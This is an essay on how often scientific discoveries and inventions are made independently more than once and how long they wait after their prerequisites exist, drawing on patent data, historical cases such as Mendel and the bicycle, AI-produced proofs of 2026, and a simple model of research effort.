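The US Patent Office used a far stricter definition of sameness. Until the first-to-invent rule ended in 2013, whenever two applicants claimed the same invention, the office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had made it first. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) collected the 1,329 interferences that ended between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with some 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent.

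This figure surely underestimates how often people solve the same problem. Two engineers who design different valves for the same purpose will file different claims, which won't lead to an interference. The figure also leaves out inventors who gave up before filing because they had heard about a rival. Ganguli and colleagues found that the inventors in interference cases were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs of inventors, which suggests that some had drawn on the same local knowledge.

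Clancy's other patent estimate, that somebody remakes up to 8 percent of inventions within a decade, is a rough calculation from two sets of data. In a large sample of patents, examiners cited about 14 percent as grounds for rejecting a later application for lack of novelty. But applicants often narrow their claims after such a rejection and get a patent. In a separate sample, examiners objected to 56 percent of applications for lack of novelty at some stage, and 32 percent of applications never became patents. If lack of novelty caused all of those failures, then 32/56, or 57 percent, of the applications that drew this objection never became patents. Multiplying 14 percent by 57 percent gives 8 percent.

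Clancy calls this an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on the share of patents that blocked somebody else's application. The true rate of reinvention could be lower, because some blocked applicants had seen the earlier patent and tried to adapt it, or higher, because people who find their idea in the patent records usually don't apply.

### Lemley and his critics

A rate of 0.02 percent is hard to reconcile with Lemley's view that nearly all important inventions have several independent inventors. Lemley supports his view with 33 case histories and with the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas, which don't give the total number of inventions from which their examples were drawn. He also cites evidence that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. Because owners seldom sue over a worthless patent, this share of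 lawsuits mostly concerns valuable inventions.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked Lemley's article on the patent law site IPWatchdog (2011). They objected that the theory of evolution and the discovery of oxygen are not patentable inventions, and that he had not compared what the supposed co-inventors claimed. In their view, interferences are the definitive evidence and show that simultaneous invention is very rare. They checked four of the 33 cases and found errors in all four. For instance, Lemley had credited William Sawyer and Albon Man with the light bulb, but according to IPWatchdog, a court held their patent invalid and their lamps lasted only a few hours.

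Howells and Katznelson asked why anyone should trust the other 29 cases. If half of the 33 cases were sound, four drawn at random would all be bad only about 5 percent of the time. But their four were hardly a random sample, since they included the light bulb, Lemley's main example. In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) pointed out that they had not challenged the telephone, the telegraph or the computer, and that they had ignored Joseph Swan's competing light bulb. He also restated his claim, saying that the most significant inventions were often cases of "sequential improvement or simultaneous invention".

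Lemley's critics objected to the word "sequential", and they had a point. An improvement on someone else's machine is not a multiple. It may well be a link in a prerequisite chain, but then the evidence is the chain itself, not duplication. Lemley is more convincing on how similar two inventions must be to count as the same. The exact wording of a patent claim matters to a court, but someone who wants to know whether the world would have had electric light without Thomas Edison should count Swan's lamp, however different its claims.

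### Potter's count of famous inventions

Unlike Lemley, who chose his own examples, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took his from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he looked for other people who had independently pursued each of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105, or 55 percent. For 72, or 38 percent of the total, more than one person had succeeded or come close.

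The higher figure includes serious attempts that failed and descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld described a type of transistor in a 1926 patent, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own. Potter thinks the device was almost certainly impossible to build with the materials of the time. So someone can have an idea before its prerequisites exist, which is different from two people using the same new prerequisite.

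The 38 percent figure is better evidence, but Potter still defines sameness broadly. He counts the very different steam turbines of Parsons and de Laval as a multiple. He also sets no limit on the time between inventions. He does exclude obvious copying. For example, he does not count Thomas Hancock as a second inventor of vulcanized rubber, because Hancock began by examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But when the literature describes two efforts as independent, Potter generally accepts this without investigating much further.

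Potter's rates can't be applied to inventions in general, mainly because of his sample. Wikipedia's editors chose inventions that changed history, and historians have written far more about rival claimants to those than to ordinary ones. Potter doubts that anyone could repeat the exercise for minor inventions, because hardly anyone recorded who else was working on them.

The table sets his results beside the others.

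| Source | What the rate is a share of | Time allowed between duplicates | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, with Clancy's adjustment | Research projects that lost to a rival | The length of a project | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein projects in a race | A few months | About 5%, half of them losers |
| Painter and colleagues | New technical terms in one field | The same calendar year | 5.6%, probably too high |
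| Bikard | Biomedical papers | No fixed limit | One pair per 2,700 papers, certainly too low |
| Ganguli and colleagues, with Clancy's denominator | Successful US patent applications | Nearly simultaneous claims | 0.02% |
| Clancy | US patents that blocked a later application | About ten years | At most 8% |
| Potter | Historic inventions | No limit | 38% for successes and near-successes, 55% for all efforts |

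The often-quoted 2 to 3 percent for scientific discoveries is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that a project will lose to a nearly simultaneous rival, but not of the chance that someone else would eventually have made the discovery.

### Crowds around visible targets

Potter's rates are many times higher than those for ordinary papers and patents, even though he used no new technique for detecting duplicates. The importance of his inventions probably explains much of the difference. Clancy finds in several kinds of data that more important work is duplicated more often. Frequently cited scientists were more likely to tell Hagstrom that somebody had beaten them, even after allowing for how many papers they had published. Patents that their owners keep paying to renew are more likely to block later applications. Papers on proteins that teams were racing to study received 26 citations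 in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins.

However, citations are counted after a race, which may itself have drawn attention to the protein. To avoid this problem, Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations using information scientists could have had before starting, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers had already discussed it. The more promising a protein looked, the more teams worked on it. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

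Hill and Stein also find in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) that teams finished promising structures sooner and did poorer work on them. Both effects were weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, as one would expect if competition for credit caused them.

Crowding therefore looks like a real cause of multiples, rather than an impression created by historians studying famous discoveries more closely, because the data bank records obscure proteins just as carefully. Crowding also weakens the inference from multiples to prerequisites. Structural biologists had much the same methods, and although some proteins were harder to crystallize, thousands of structures were within reach at any one time, and teams did not race to solve most of them. Prerequisites explain why two teams could solve the same structure, but the protein's obvious importance explains much better why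 both tried.

The rate of duplication may greatly affect how easily science could replace a lost discovery. If somebody else has a 10 percent chance each year of making a discovery, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. If the yearly chance is only 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody makes it rises to between 54 and 67 percent. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup for ideas that people can see will be important, but very little for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later.

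Potter is less worried about the second group. His list includes discoveries such as electrical induction, whose value he thinks people recognized only afterwards, and the list's overall rate of multiples is still high. But he did not calculate separate rates for the two groups, and he admits that this makes his evidence weak. The inventions that everyone wanted at the time could account for most of his multiples.

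### Duplicates that publication prevents

All these studies may undercount duplicate discoveries if Merton was right that most discoveries made only once would have been made again had the first not been published. The figures above don't settle whether he was right, because the answer depends on how long a period they cover.

Clancy treats the 2 to 3 percent as a chance per project, and assumes that a project takes one or two years. At 2.5 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes a given discovery in the next twenty years is 60 percent, so Merton would be wrong about the typical discovery. But Hill and Stein counted a rival only if it finished during the few months when the winner's structure was secret. If 2.5 percent is the chance for four months, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery in twenty years (sixty such periods) falls to 0.975^60, or 22 percent. Merton would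 then be right about most discoveries. Both calculations assume that new rivals would keep appearing at the same rate for two decades, which is doubtful.

A change in patent law provides a more direct test. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, note that one purpose of publishing patents is to reduce duplicated research. Until 2000, the US Patent Office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Since then, it has published most applications after 18 months. According to Clancy, a 2020 study by Lück and colleagues found that this change led to 5 to 15 percent fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. So news of an invention prevents some duplicates. The total effect of publication could be much larger, since the reform only brought the news forward, and inventors can easily overlook a published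 application.

Hill and Stein identified teams of protein researchers that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's structure came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost at the last moment, and they tended to add further structures and write more about what the protein does. Without the news, many of them would probably have published much the same result as the winner. Instead they produced something different, and the main count of races leaves them out. Merton's hidden multiples evidently exist, at least among teams that are already well into a project.

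It is harder to tell whether people who had not yet started would also have made the discovery. Wars offer some evidence, because they can cut scientists off from each other for years. In the First World War, enemy journals arrived more than a year late, and the share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by 85 percent. If publication were the main thing preventing duplication, the two sides should have started to repeat each other's work. Clancy describes a 2018 study in which Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' research grew less alike every year until the war ended. Titles are a crude measure, though, and the research could have grown less alike on average even if the two sides duplicated a few important results.

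The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When contact resumed around 1990, he asked a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Americans also began to cite Soviet papers much more often, which suggests that they had not already made all of the same discoveries themselves.

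Yet the sudden arrival of several decades of Soviet results did not obviously transform American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain earlier, or Americans may have found them independently. If Americans did find them independently, mathematics resembles structural biology, where rivals duplicate the results that many people want but few of the others.

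## How long discoveries wait after their prerequisites exist

Two people can independently make the same discovery in the same month, a century after its prerequisites were all in place. Counting simultaneous discoveries therefore can't establish whether missing prerequisites delayed a discovery. The time between the last prerequisite and the first discovery is more direct evidence.

Suppose that once a discovery becomes possible, there is a fixed chance h each year that somebody makes it. The average wait is then about 1/h years. If h is 50 percent, discoveries wait two years on average, and if h is 2 percent, they wait fifty. Prerequisites can determine how fast science advances only if h is usually high. Astronomers saw sunspots two years after the telescope was invented, which is consistent with a high h, but many inventions seem to have waited for decades or centuries.

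### Inventions that could have come earlier

The bicycle is the best-known example of a long delay. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technological progress, asked why nobody had built one before the nineteenth century, since it is a simple machine that requires no science. People had been interested in human-powered vehicles for centuries, so lack of interest doesn't explain the delay. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a carriage powered by its driver, and in 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam set out the advantages of traveling without horses. Jean-Pierre Blanchard built a human-powered carriage in the late eighteenth century that went the dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. But these inventors all copied the four-wheeled carriage, which was probably too heavy for people to drive.

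Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, also began with a four-wheeled vehicle, in 1813. In 1817 he built a machine with two wheels in line, which the rider straddled and pushed along with his feet. It reached 12 miles an hour. It was made of wood, with iron tires on the wheels, so a medieval clockmaker or a Roman carpenter could probably have built something like it.

French makers added pedals to Drais's two-wheeler only in the 1860s, by putting cranks on the front wheel, unless one of the disputed claims going back to 1839 is correct. Cranks had been used to turn grindstones for many centuries before Drais. His machine was a fad in Europe in 1818 and 1819, so many mechanics must have seen one. IEEE Spectrum describes the delay as puzzling, since the same decades produced locomotives and steamships, but also notes that Drais's machine was heavy and clumsy and that few roads were hard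 enough for it.

The economic historian Anton Howes likes to cite a simpler example, the flying shuttle, which John Kay invented in 1733. A weaver at an ordinary loom passed the shuttle from hand to hand through the threads. Kay added some wood and string so that the weaver could send it across with a tug. In a passage reprinted in Capitalism Magazine's *Howes: Innovation is the Exception, Not The Rule*, Howes points out that the device needed no new material, science or special skill, and that people had been weaving for some five thousand years.

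If weavers had a constant one-in-1,600 chance each year of hitting on Kay's idea, the probability of their taking more than 5,000 years would be only about 4 percent. So either the yearly chance was even lower, despite millions of people weaving, or something raised it not long before 1733. Howes favors a cultural change. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* he argues that people learn from others to look for improvements, and that often "it never occurs to them to do so". Kay had no unusual incentive to invent anything. In a passage Crawford quotes, Howes says that competitors pirated the shuttle and angry weavers drove Kay out of the country.

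The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the term "ideas behind their time" for ideas that could have been developed much earlier than they were. One of his examples is experimental economics, in which people trade or bargain for real money under controlled conditions. Adam Smith could have run such experiments, but they became common only after Vernon Smith took them up in the mid-twentieth century. The randomized medical trial is a similar case. In a 1648 book, Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed that doctors test bloodletting by casting lots to divide several hundred patients into two groups and counting the funerals in each. The British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, usually regarded as the first modern randomized trial of a drug, was published in 1948.

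Nobody has measured the waits for a random sample of discoveries. These examples are as hand-picked as the famous multiples, and people who collect overdue inventions look for long waits. But every list also has to leave out ideas that are possible today but that nobody has had yet, and some of those waits may be very long.

Crawford thinks that gaps of several decades between an innovation becoming possible and someone making it have nearly vanished, because companies and laboratories now put several teams on an innovation as soon as it looks possible. That is plausible for innovations that people recognize as possible, but nobody in 1700 noticed that the flying shuttle was missing, and we are no better able to notice what is missing today.

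### Mendel's laws

In all these examples, historians have to guess when the last prerequisite arrived, but Gregor Mendel's work offers a way around this problem. Everything needed to find his laws must have existed by 1866, when his paper was published, but they were not rediscovered for another 34 years. Very few biologists read the paper, so it can hardly have discouraged others from looking during that time.

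Mendel crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones, and all the hybrids had round seeds. When he let the hybrids fertilize themselves, the next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained this by supposing that each hybrid carries one factor for round seeds, A, and one for wrinkled, a, and passes on either with equal probability. A quarter of the offspring are then AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. Only the aa group is wrinkled, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1.

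The mathematics is that of tossing two coins, which Europeans had understood since the seventeenth century. Gardeners had been crossing peas for decades. In the 1820s an English grower, John Goss, reported that a seed color that had disappeared in his hybrids came back in the next generation, but he didn't publish the proportions. Darwin crossed two kinds of snapdragon and counted 88 plants of one form and 37 of the other among their grandchildren, close enough to 3 to 1 for chance to explain the difference. He published the numbers in 1868 but saw nothing special in them.

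If the last prerequisite was the crossing of peas, Mendel's discovery waited at least forty years. But the wait may have been only about a decade, because his explanation requires a single pollen cell to unite with a single egg cell, and botanists were still arguing about fertilization in the early 1850s. He spent most of that decade growing peas. He could have noticed the ratio without knowing anything about cells, though, so it is unclear whether the botany was a prerequisite or only helped.

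The 34 years after 1866 are more informative, and they partly support both sides. The discovery was possible throughout that time, but biologists who cared a great deal about heredity failed to make it, so the chance of making it in any given year was low. Then de Vries, Correns and Tschermak all reported it within a few months. If three discoveries were spread at random over 34 years, the chance of all three falling within a single year would be about 0.25%, so something had probably made the discovery more likely by 1900. Biologists had watched chromosomes divide, and August Weismann had argued that egg and sperm each carry half of the hereditary material, which made an explanation in terms of paired factors much easier to think of.

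Even this calculation assumes that the three men worked independently, which historians have questioned. All three may have owed part of their discovery to finding Mendel's paper. De Vries may have recognized the ratio only after reading it, and Correns had studied under Karl von Nägeli, a botanist to whom Mendel had described his experiments in letters.

### The reply that something was missing

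Someone who believes that prerequisites set the pace can always answer that an invention that seems overdue was still missing one, and often this is true. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines, but he had no light engine to put in them.

Possible prerequisites for the bicycle include better roads, rubber and metalworking, and the dates make some of them much more convincing than others. In the table, the goal is the safety bicycle of 1885, John Starley's design with a chain and two wheels of similar size, and the dates are from Crawford.

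| Candidate for the last prerequisite | Date | Wait until the safety bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Two wheels in line | 1817 | 68 years |
| Macadam roads | About 1820 | 65 years |
| Vulcanized rubber | 1839 | 46 years |
| Pedals | 1860s | 16 to 25 years |
| Metal frames and wire-spoke wheels | About 1870 | 15 years |
| Inflatable tires | 1888 | Three years too late |

The safety bicycle appeared either nearly seventy years after its prerequisites existed or before the last of them did, depending on what counts as a prerequisite. The inflatable tire made the bicycle much more popular, but it can't have been necessary, because the safety bicycle came first. Good roads are also a doubtful prerequisite. In Crawford's account, roads improved mostly after bicycles had become common, partly because cyclists campaigned for them. He finds the case for metalworking stronger, since a cheap, light and reliable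 chain is hard to make. But he distinguishes what a bicycle needed to sell from what an inventor needed to start experimenting, and wooden frames and drive belts would have been enough for experiments.

Demand can also be the missing element. Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793 from a wooden box, a wire mesh and a drum with wire teeth. Plantation owners easily made illegal copies, which is good evidence that neither the materials nor the skills were new. But the English spinning machines that greatly increased demand for cotton dated only from the 1760s and 1770s, and the American South was just beginning to grow short-fibered cotton, whose seeds were very hard to remove. Whitney was not very late, measured from the rise in demand. Demand doesn't explain the flying shuttle's delay, because wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages.

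A defender can then argue that a concept was missing, but this reply risks becoming impossible to refute. The builders of human-powered carriages lacked the idea of two wheels in line. If that idea counts as a prerequisite of the two-wheeler, every invention is its own last prerequisite and every wait is zero. Howes's "improving mentality" raises a similar difficulty. It may well explain why Kay's century produced so many inventions, but if historians infer its absence from a lack of inventions, that absence can't also explain the lack.

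A claim that some prerequisite was still missing can be checked. Historians should be able to date the missing item without relying on the date of the invention. If people who were told of the invention could copy it with older materials, those materials were sufficient. Other places that acquired the item should also have made the invention soon afterwards. If the item is a market or a change in attitudes, it no longer supports the original theory, in which earlier discoveries determine when later ones are made, because markets and attitudes could in principle have changed a century earlier with the same technology.

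The steam engine shows how such an argument can make progress. In the usual history, Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 depended on the discovery, in the 1640s and 1650s, that air has weight and can push a piston into a vacuum. That prerequisite is specific and can be dated, and it implies a wait of about sixty years. Howes has investigated whether people were exploiting atmospheric pressure earlier than this history allows. If they were, a lack of science wasn't what delayed the engine. Historians can answer that question from documents, unlike the question of whether Europe had the right mentality.

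### Discoveries without close rivals

Long waits suggest that prerequisite knowledge alone doesn't produce discoveries promptly. Some discoveries may also have depended on one person, without whom they would have come much later.

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked which scientific advances had been most ahead of their time in this sense. He was struck by how continuous the history of science looks, with most breakthroughs building on ideas already in circulation. He suggested adjusting for the general speed of science, since making a discovery a decade early in the twentieth century seems about as impressive as making one fifty years early in ancient Greece. In 2024 the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. He reasoned that researchers who want to change the course of a field can learn more from these cases than from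 multiples, where somebody else would soon have done the work.

Wentworth's own suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory and Albert Einstein's special relativity. Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy telephone line or radio link has a definite capacity, a rate below which messages can be sent with as few errors as one likes. Engineers at Shannon's employer had begun measuring information in the 1920s, but no one else is known to have been close to discovering this theorem.

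Special relativity is a much weaker example. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz had the equations that relate the measurements of moving observers, and Henri Poincaré had discussed how such observers would set their clocks. Einstein later wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery. His contribution was to treat the equations as facts about space and time and to drop the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Lorentz still believed in the ether even after reading Einstein's paper. The mathematics was therefore close to a multiple discovery, but the interpretation might have taken longer without Einstein. His biographer Walter Isaacson guesses at least ten years.

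General relativity has a stronger claim. Einstein began in 1907 from the observation that a person in free fall feels no weight, and by 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The mathematician David Hilbert is often named as a co-discoverer because he submitted a paper on the equations of gravity five days before Einstein presented the final version in November 1915. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer and was working on Einstein's question with Einstein's concepts, so he was a rival only for the last step. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had his own theory of gravity, but it too grew out of special relativity and an exchange of ideas with Einstein.

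No one knows how long physicists would have taken to find general relativity without Einstein, but some people have put the date as late as the 1970s. That date has a little support, because by then particle physicists had derived the same equations another way, starting from a hypothetical particle that carries gravity and without assuming curvature. However, they already knew what answer they were looking for, which must have helped.

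A short wait after the last prerequisite doesn't show that anyone else was about to make the discovery. General relativity came only ten years after special relativity, which it required, or seven years after Hermann Minkowski's 1908 geometry of space-time, if that counts as a prerequisite. But Einstein developed both theories of relativity himself, so the short wait may be due to his speed rather than to the state of physics.

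The basic objection to all such claims is that a singleton is very hard to verify, because other people stop looking once someone publishes. Merton looked in notebooks and letters for traces of beaten rivals, but finding none proves little, since people seldom keep work they never finished. Many supposed singletons fail even a simple check of earlier publications. Alfred Wegener is famous as the lone advocate of continental drift, which he proposed in 1912, but the American geologist Frank Taylor had published a similar theory in 1910.

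Only discoveries that were ignored or unknown to others can properly test the claim, and someone else often made them again later. Others eventually rediscovered Mendel's results, and many scientists rediscovered Cavendish's. But ignored discoveries are not typical. Scientists who don't see the point of a result are also unlikely to look for it, so these cases probably overstate how long a second discovery would take for a result everyone wanted. Bowler's argument that natural selection would have come decades later without Darwin has the same problem, and is further complicated by Wallace's independent discovery of it.

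### The AI proofs of 2026

Waits are easier to date in mathematics, because a proof shows which earlier results it uses. In 1899 Frank Morley found that if each angle of any triangle is divided into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. Ordinary trigonometry is enough to prove this, and mathematicians had been studying triangles for more than two thousand years. They had little reason to study these lines, since most angles can't be divided into three equal parts with ruler and compass.

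The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are a more useful test, because many able people had been trying to prove them for decades. If a new proof relies on old tools, the obstacle was probably that nobody had tried the right combination of them. If it relies on something new, the field may have been missing a prerequisite.

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP seems at first to use old tools. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates the conjecture to 1979. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists the proof's main ingredients in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a 1980s theory for comparing algebraic objects when one has a great many copies of them, splits the problem into two cases. An argument about the rank of matrices handles one case, and diagonalization handles the other. Diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest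 trick in the book", goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century. One builds an object that differs from the first item on a list in one respect, from the second in another, and so on, so that it can't be on the list.

If these were the only prerequisites, a proof had been possible since about 1990 and the wait was around 35 years. Progress in the meantime had been very slow. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that the best lower bounds for general circuits still dated from 1973 and 1983. However, the proof may have needed more than these prerequisites, because it used a variant of Strassen's theory that somebody had to develop. Zhang cites the Cambridge computer scientist Tom Gur as saying that the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

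The case also shows that a field can badly misjudge its own prerequisites. Neither company's proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a program Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began around 2001 to separate the permanent from the determinant with deep results from algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. Many experts had regarded it as the most promising route, and anyone who listed the prerequisites for VP ≠ VNP in 2020 might well have included several of its unproved theorems.

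The Unique Games Conjecture seems to point the other way. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002, and it implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Here, a code is a way of writing down a proposed solution with so much repetition that a checker can catch most errors by looking in a few random places. The new code is different from the long code and the short code used in earlier work.

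So the field lacked a step, at least on this route. But the AI system invented the code while working out the proof, and nothing Moshkovitz says suggests that the code had to wait for some other recent result. If it could have been built in 2005, then finding it was part of finding the proof. She also thinks there may be a more natural proof that uses a different code, in which case the new one was never a prerequisite. The fact that the code is new doesn't by itself show that a missing step set the date. Showing that would require finding something in the proof that was unavailable until shortly before 2026.

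Moshkovitz noted that OpenAI also released proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture's main applications that don't rely on the conjecture. One of these proofs concerns the hardness of Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. The conjecture was therefore not a necessary prerequisite for that result, though it could easily have seemed like one because researchers had derived the result from it for more than twenty years.

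The strongest evidence that problems had gone unsolved for lack of search is that so many were solved at once. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released 372 major results on a single day, in nearly every area of mathematics. One is a method for multiplying large numbers faster than a limit that had stood since the 1960s, and another is a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. All were found with a much more powerful way of searching, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the last mathematical prerequisite for each had arrived in the same year.

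If the AI model counts as the last prerequisite, since it is a tool, then all 372 waits were short. Counting it would be fair if people could never have found the proofs without it, but nobody knows that, and it is probably false for results that mathematicians had been getting close to. Aaronson describes one of the 372, about the limits of a certain kind of quantum circuit, as a result that many of his colleagues had nearly reached. Treating extra search as a prerequisite also abandons the theory's main point, that the pace depended on earlier discoveries and not on the number of people looking.

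AI's sudden success on some problems is not evidence about the ones it failed to solve, and some of those may depend on a result that has not been found yet.

### How independent the AI proofs were

VP ≠ VNP is also the most striking multiple of 2026, so it matters whether the second proof was independent of the first. 新智元 reports that the two proofs took different routes, but Aaronson, whose opinion carries more weight here, thought on a first reading that the techniques looked similar. Both proofs have a difficult step that compresses or shortens something, followed by diagonalization.

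OpenAI almost certainly didn't copy Anthropic's paper that afternoon. Its release included about 440,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, compared with 73,000 for Anthropic's. Stronger evidence is that it proved a weaker bound than the one already public, which a copyist would have had little reason to do. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so the gap of less than four hours between the releases probably reflects a business decision. The discoveries themselves could have been weeks apart.

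Some of the same information had also guided the two companies. OpenAI's October release included a better lower bound on how large a determinant has to be to express a permanent, a problem closely related to VP ≠ VNP. Anyone who read it could see that AI systems were making progress on the permanent. Quanta Magazine also observes that AI companies seem particularly keen to settle P versus NP, and many experts thought that would require proving VP ≠ VNP first.

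In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine reports that the announcement came 12 hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI models, some of them OpenAI's. Both efforts relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba, who had developed the key approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumors of his method had reached OpenAI before he could publish. Whether or not that is true, the efforts had a clear common prerequisite in Córdoba's approach, which makes the case one of the better examples for the prerequisite view, though a weak example of independent discovery.

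Even without rumors, two AI systems that solve the same problem are poor evidence of independent discovery. Their makers train them by similar methods on much the same books and papers, so they are likely to produce the same ideas and miss the same ones. Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of solving a problem whose prerequisites exist and a 10 percent chance of solving one whose prerequisites do not. A single success is then eight times as likely if the prerequisites exist. A second success by an independent system multiplies that ratio by eight again, to 64. If the second system is so similar that it always succeeds when the first does, the ratio stays at eight, and two successes are no better evidence than one. The real ratio must lie between eight and 64. Trammell raises the same concern about AI researchers in general.

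P versus NP may soon provide a fairer test of the prerequisite view than anything in the historical record, because people have stated their expectations in advance. If VP ≠ VNP was the last missing prerequisite, a proof that P ≠ NP should follow quickly, given how much computing power is aimed at it. Aaronson doesn't rule out a proof within days or months. Fortnow doesn't expect one that soon, because ordinary computation can exploit far more than addition and multiplication, and he thinks the new proofs offer no technique for handling this. He considers the problem still "far out of reach for man or machine".

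## What a prerequisite chain implies about adding researchers

If someone proves that P ≠ NP, historians will be able to list the earlier results the proof needed, but they won't be able to tell from that list how much sooner twice as many people would have found them. Yudkowsky approaches this question through serial depth, which he illustrates with the brain. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes no more than about a hundred consecutive steps, even if billions of neurons take part.

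Yudkowsky thinks science depends more on time than on the number of researchers: "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". His main evidence is that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were far more scientists in the later period. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. He also cites a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and an internet team that chose its moves by majority vote. About five thousand people voted on a typical move, and the team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.

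Besides serial depth, he considers that problems get harder and that new ideas have to wait for their opponents to retire, but he mostly suspects faults in scientific institutions. For example, an organization may have room for only one to five "heroes" who are allowed to matter, which would explain why a startup of ten people can seem as inventive as a company of ten thousand. Universities may also not know how to produce scientists, even though they can produce PhDs.

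Economists have since measured this pattern more carefully for particular technologies. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that the number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling about every two years since the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it had grown about eighteenfold. They calculated effort by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage, which the OECD points out is not a headcount. A laboratory that spends ten salaries on a machine counts as having hired ten people.

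Any of Yudkowsky's explanations could account for a rise in research effort without a faster pace of discovery. They have very different implications for hiring, which a simple model makes easier to see.

### Why more people shorten every step

Suppose N researchers are looking for the next discovery in a chain, and each has a chance h per year of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−Nht), and the search lasts 1/(Nh) years on average. If n discoveries must come in order, and everyone moves on to the next one as soon as somebody makes the last, the whole chain takes an average of

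n/(Nh)

years. With ten researchers and h at 2 percent, each search takes five years and a chain of four discoveries takes twenty. With twenty researchers the chain takes ten years.

Doubling the number of researchers, N, halves the time needed to complete a chain of any length, because every prerequisite was once the next thing to find, and twice as many people find it in half the time. A chain of four hundred discoveries takes a hundred times as long as a chain of four, but doubling N halves the time for both. The length of a chain alone is therefore no reason to expect poor returns from adding researchers.

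Yudkowsky points out that Intel never doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast. The formula makes this argument stronger than it first appears. A step occupies N people for 1/(Nh) years, so it takes 1/h researcher-years however many people share the work. If research consisted only of search, Intel could have doubled its staff and halved the time between generations of chips without paying more for the research behind each one. Its decision not to do so suggests that doubling the staff would not have halved the time. Another possible reason is that a chip company has to earn back the cost of one factory before it builds the next. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, suggested that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries by people elsewhere.

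The model assumes that every researcher learns of each discovery instantly. Without sharing, each researcher would have to make all four discoveries alone, which takes one person 200 years on average. The fastest of ten would need about 78 years, compared with 20 if they shared their results. The fastest of a hundred would need about 37 years, compared with two. So most of the benefit of adding researchers comes from letting everyone start from the latest discovery. The model also assumes that researchers try different things. A hundred people who all have the same idea would progress little faster than one.

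### Steps that take a minimum time

Now suppose that each step also includes a minimum step time of d years, which no number of people can shorten. The chain then takes

n(d + 1/(Nh))

years. The table uses four steps and an h of 2 percent a year.

| Researchers | Average search per step | Chain if d = 0 | Chain if d = 5 years | Researcher-years if d = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 20 years | 40 years | 400 |
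| 100 | 6 months | 2 years | 22 years | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 10 weeks | 20.2 years | 20,200 |

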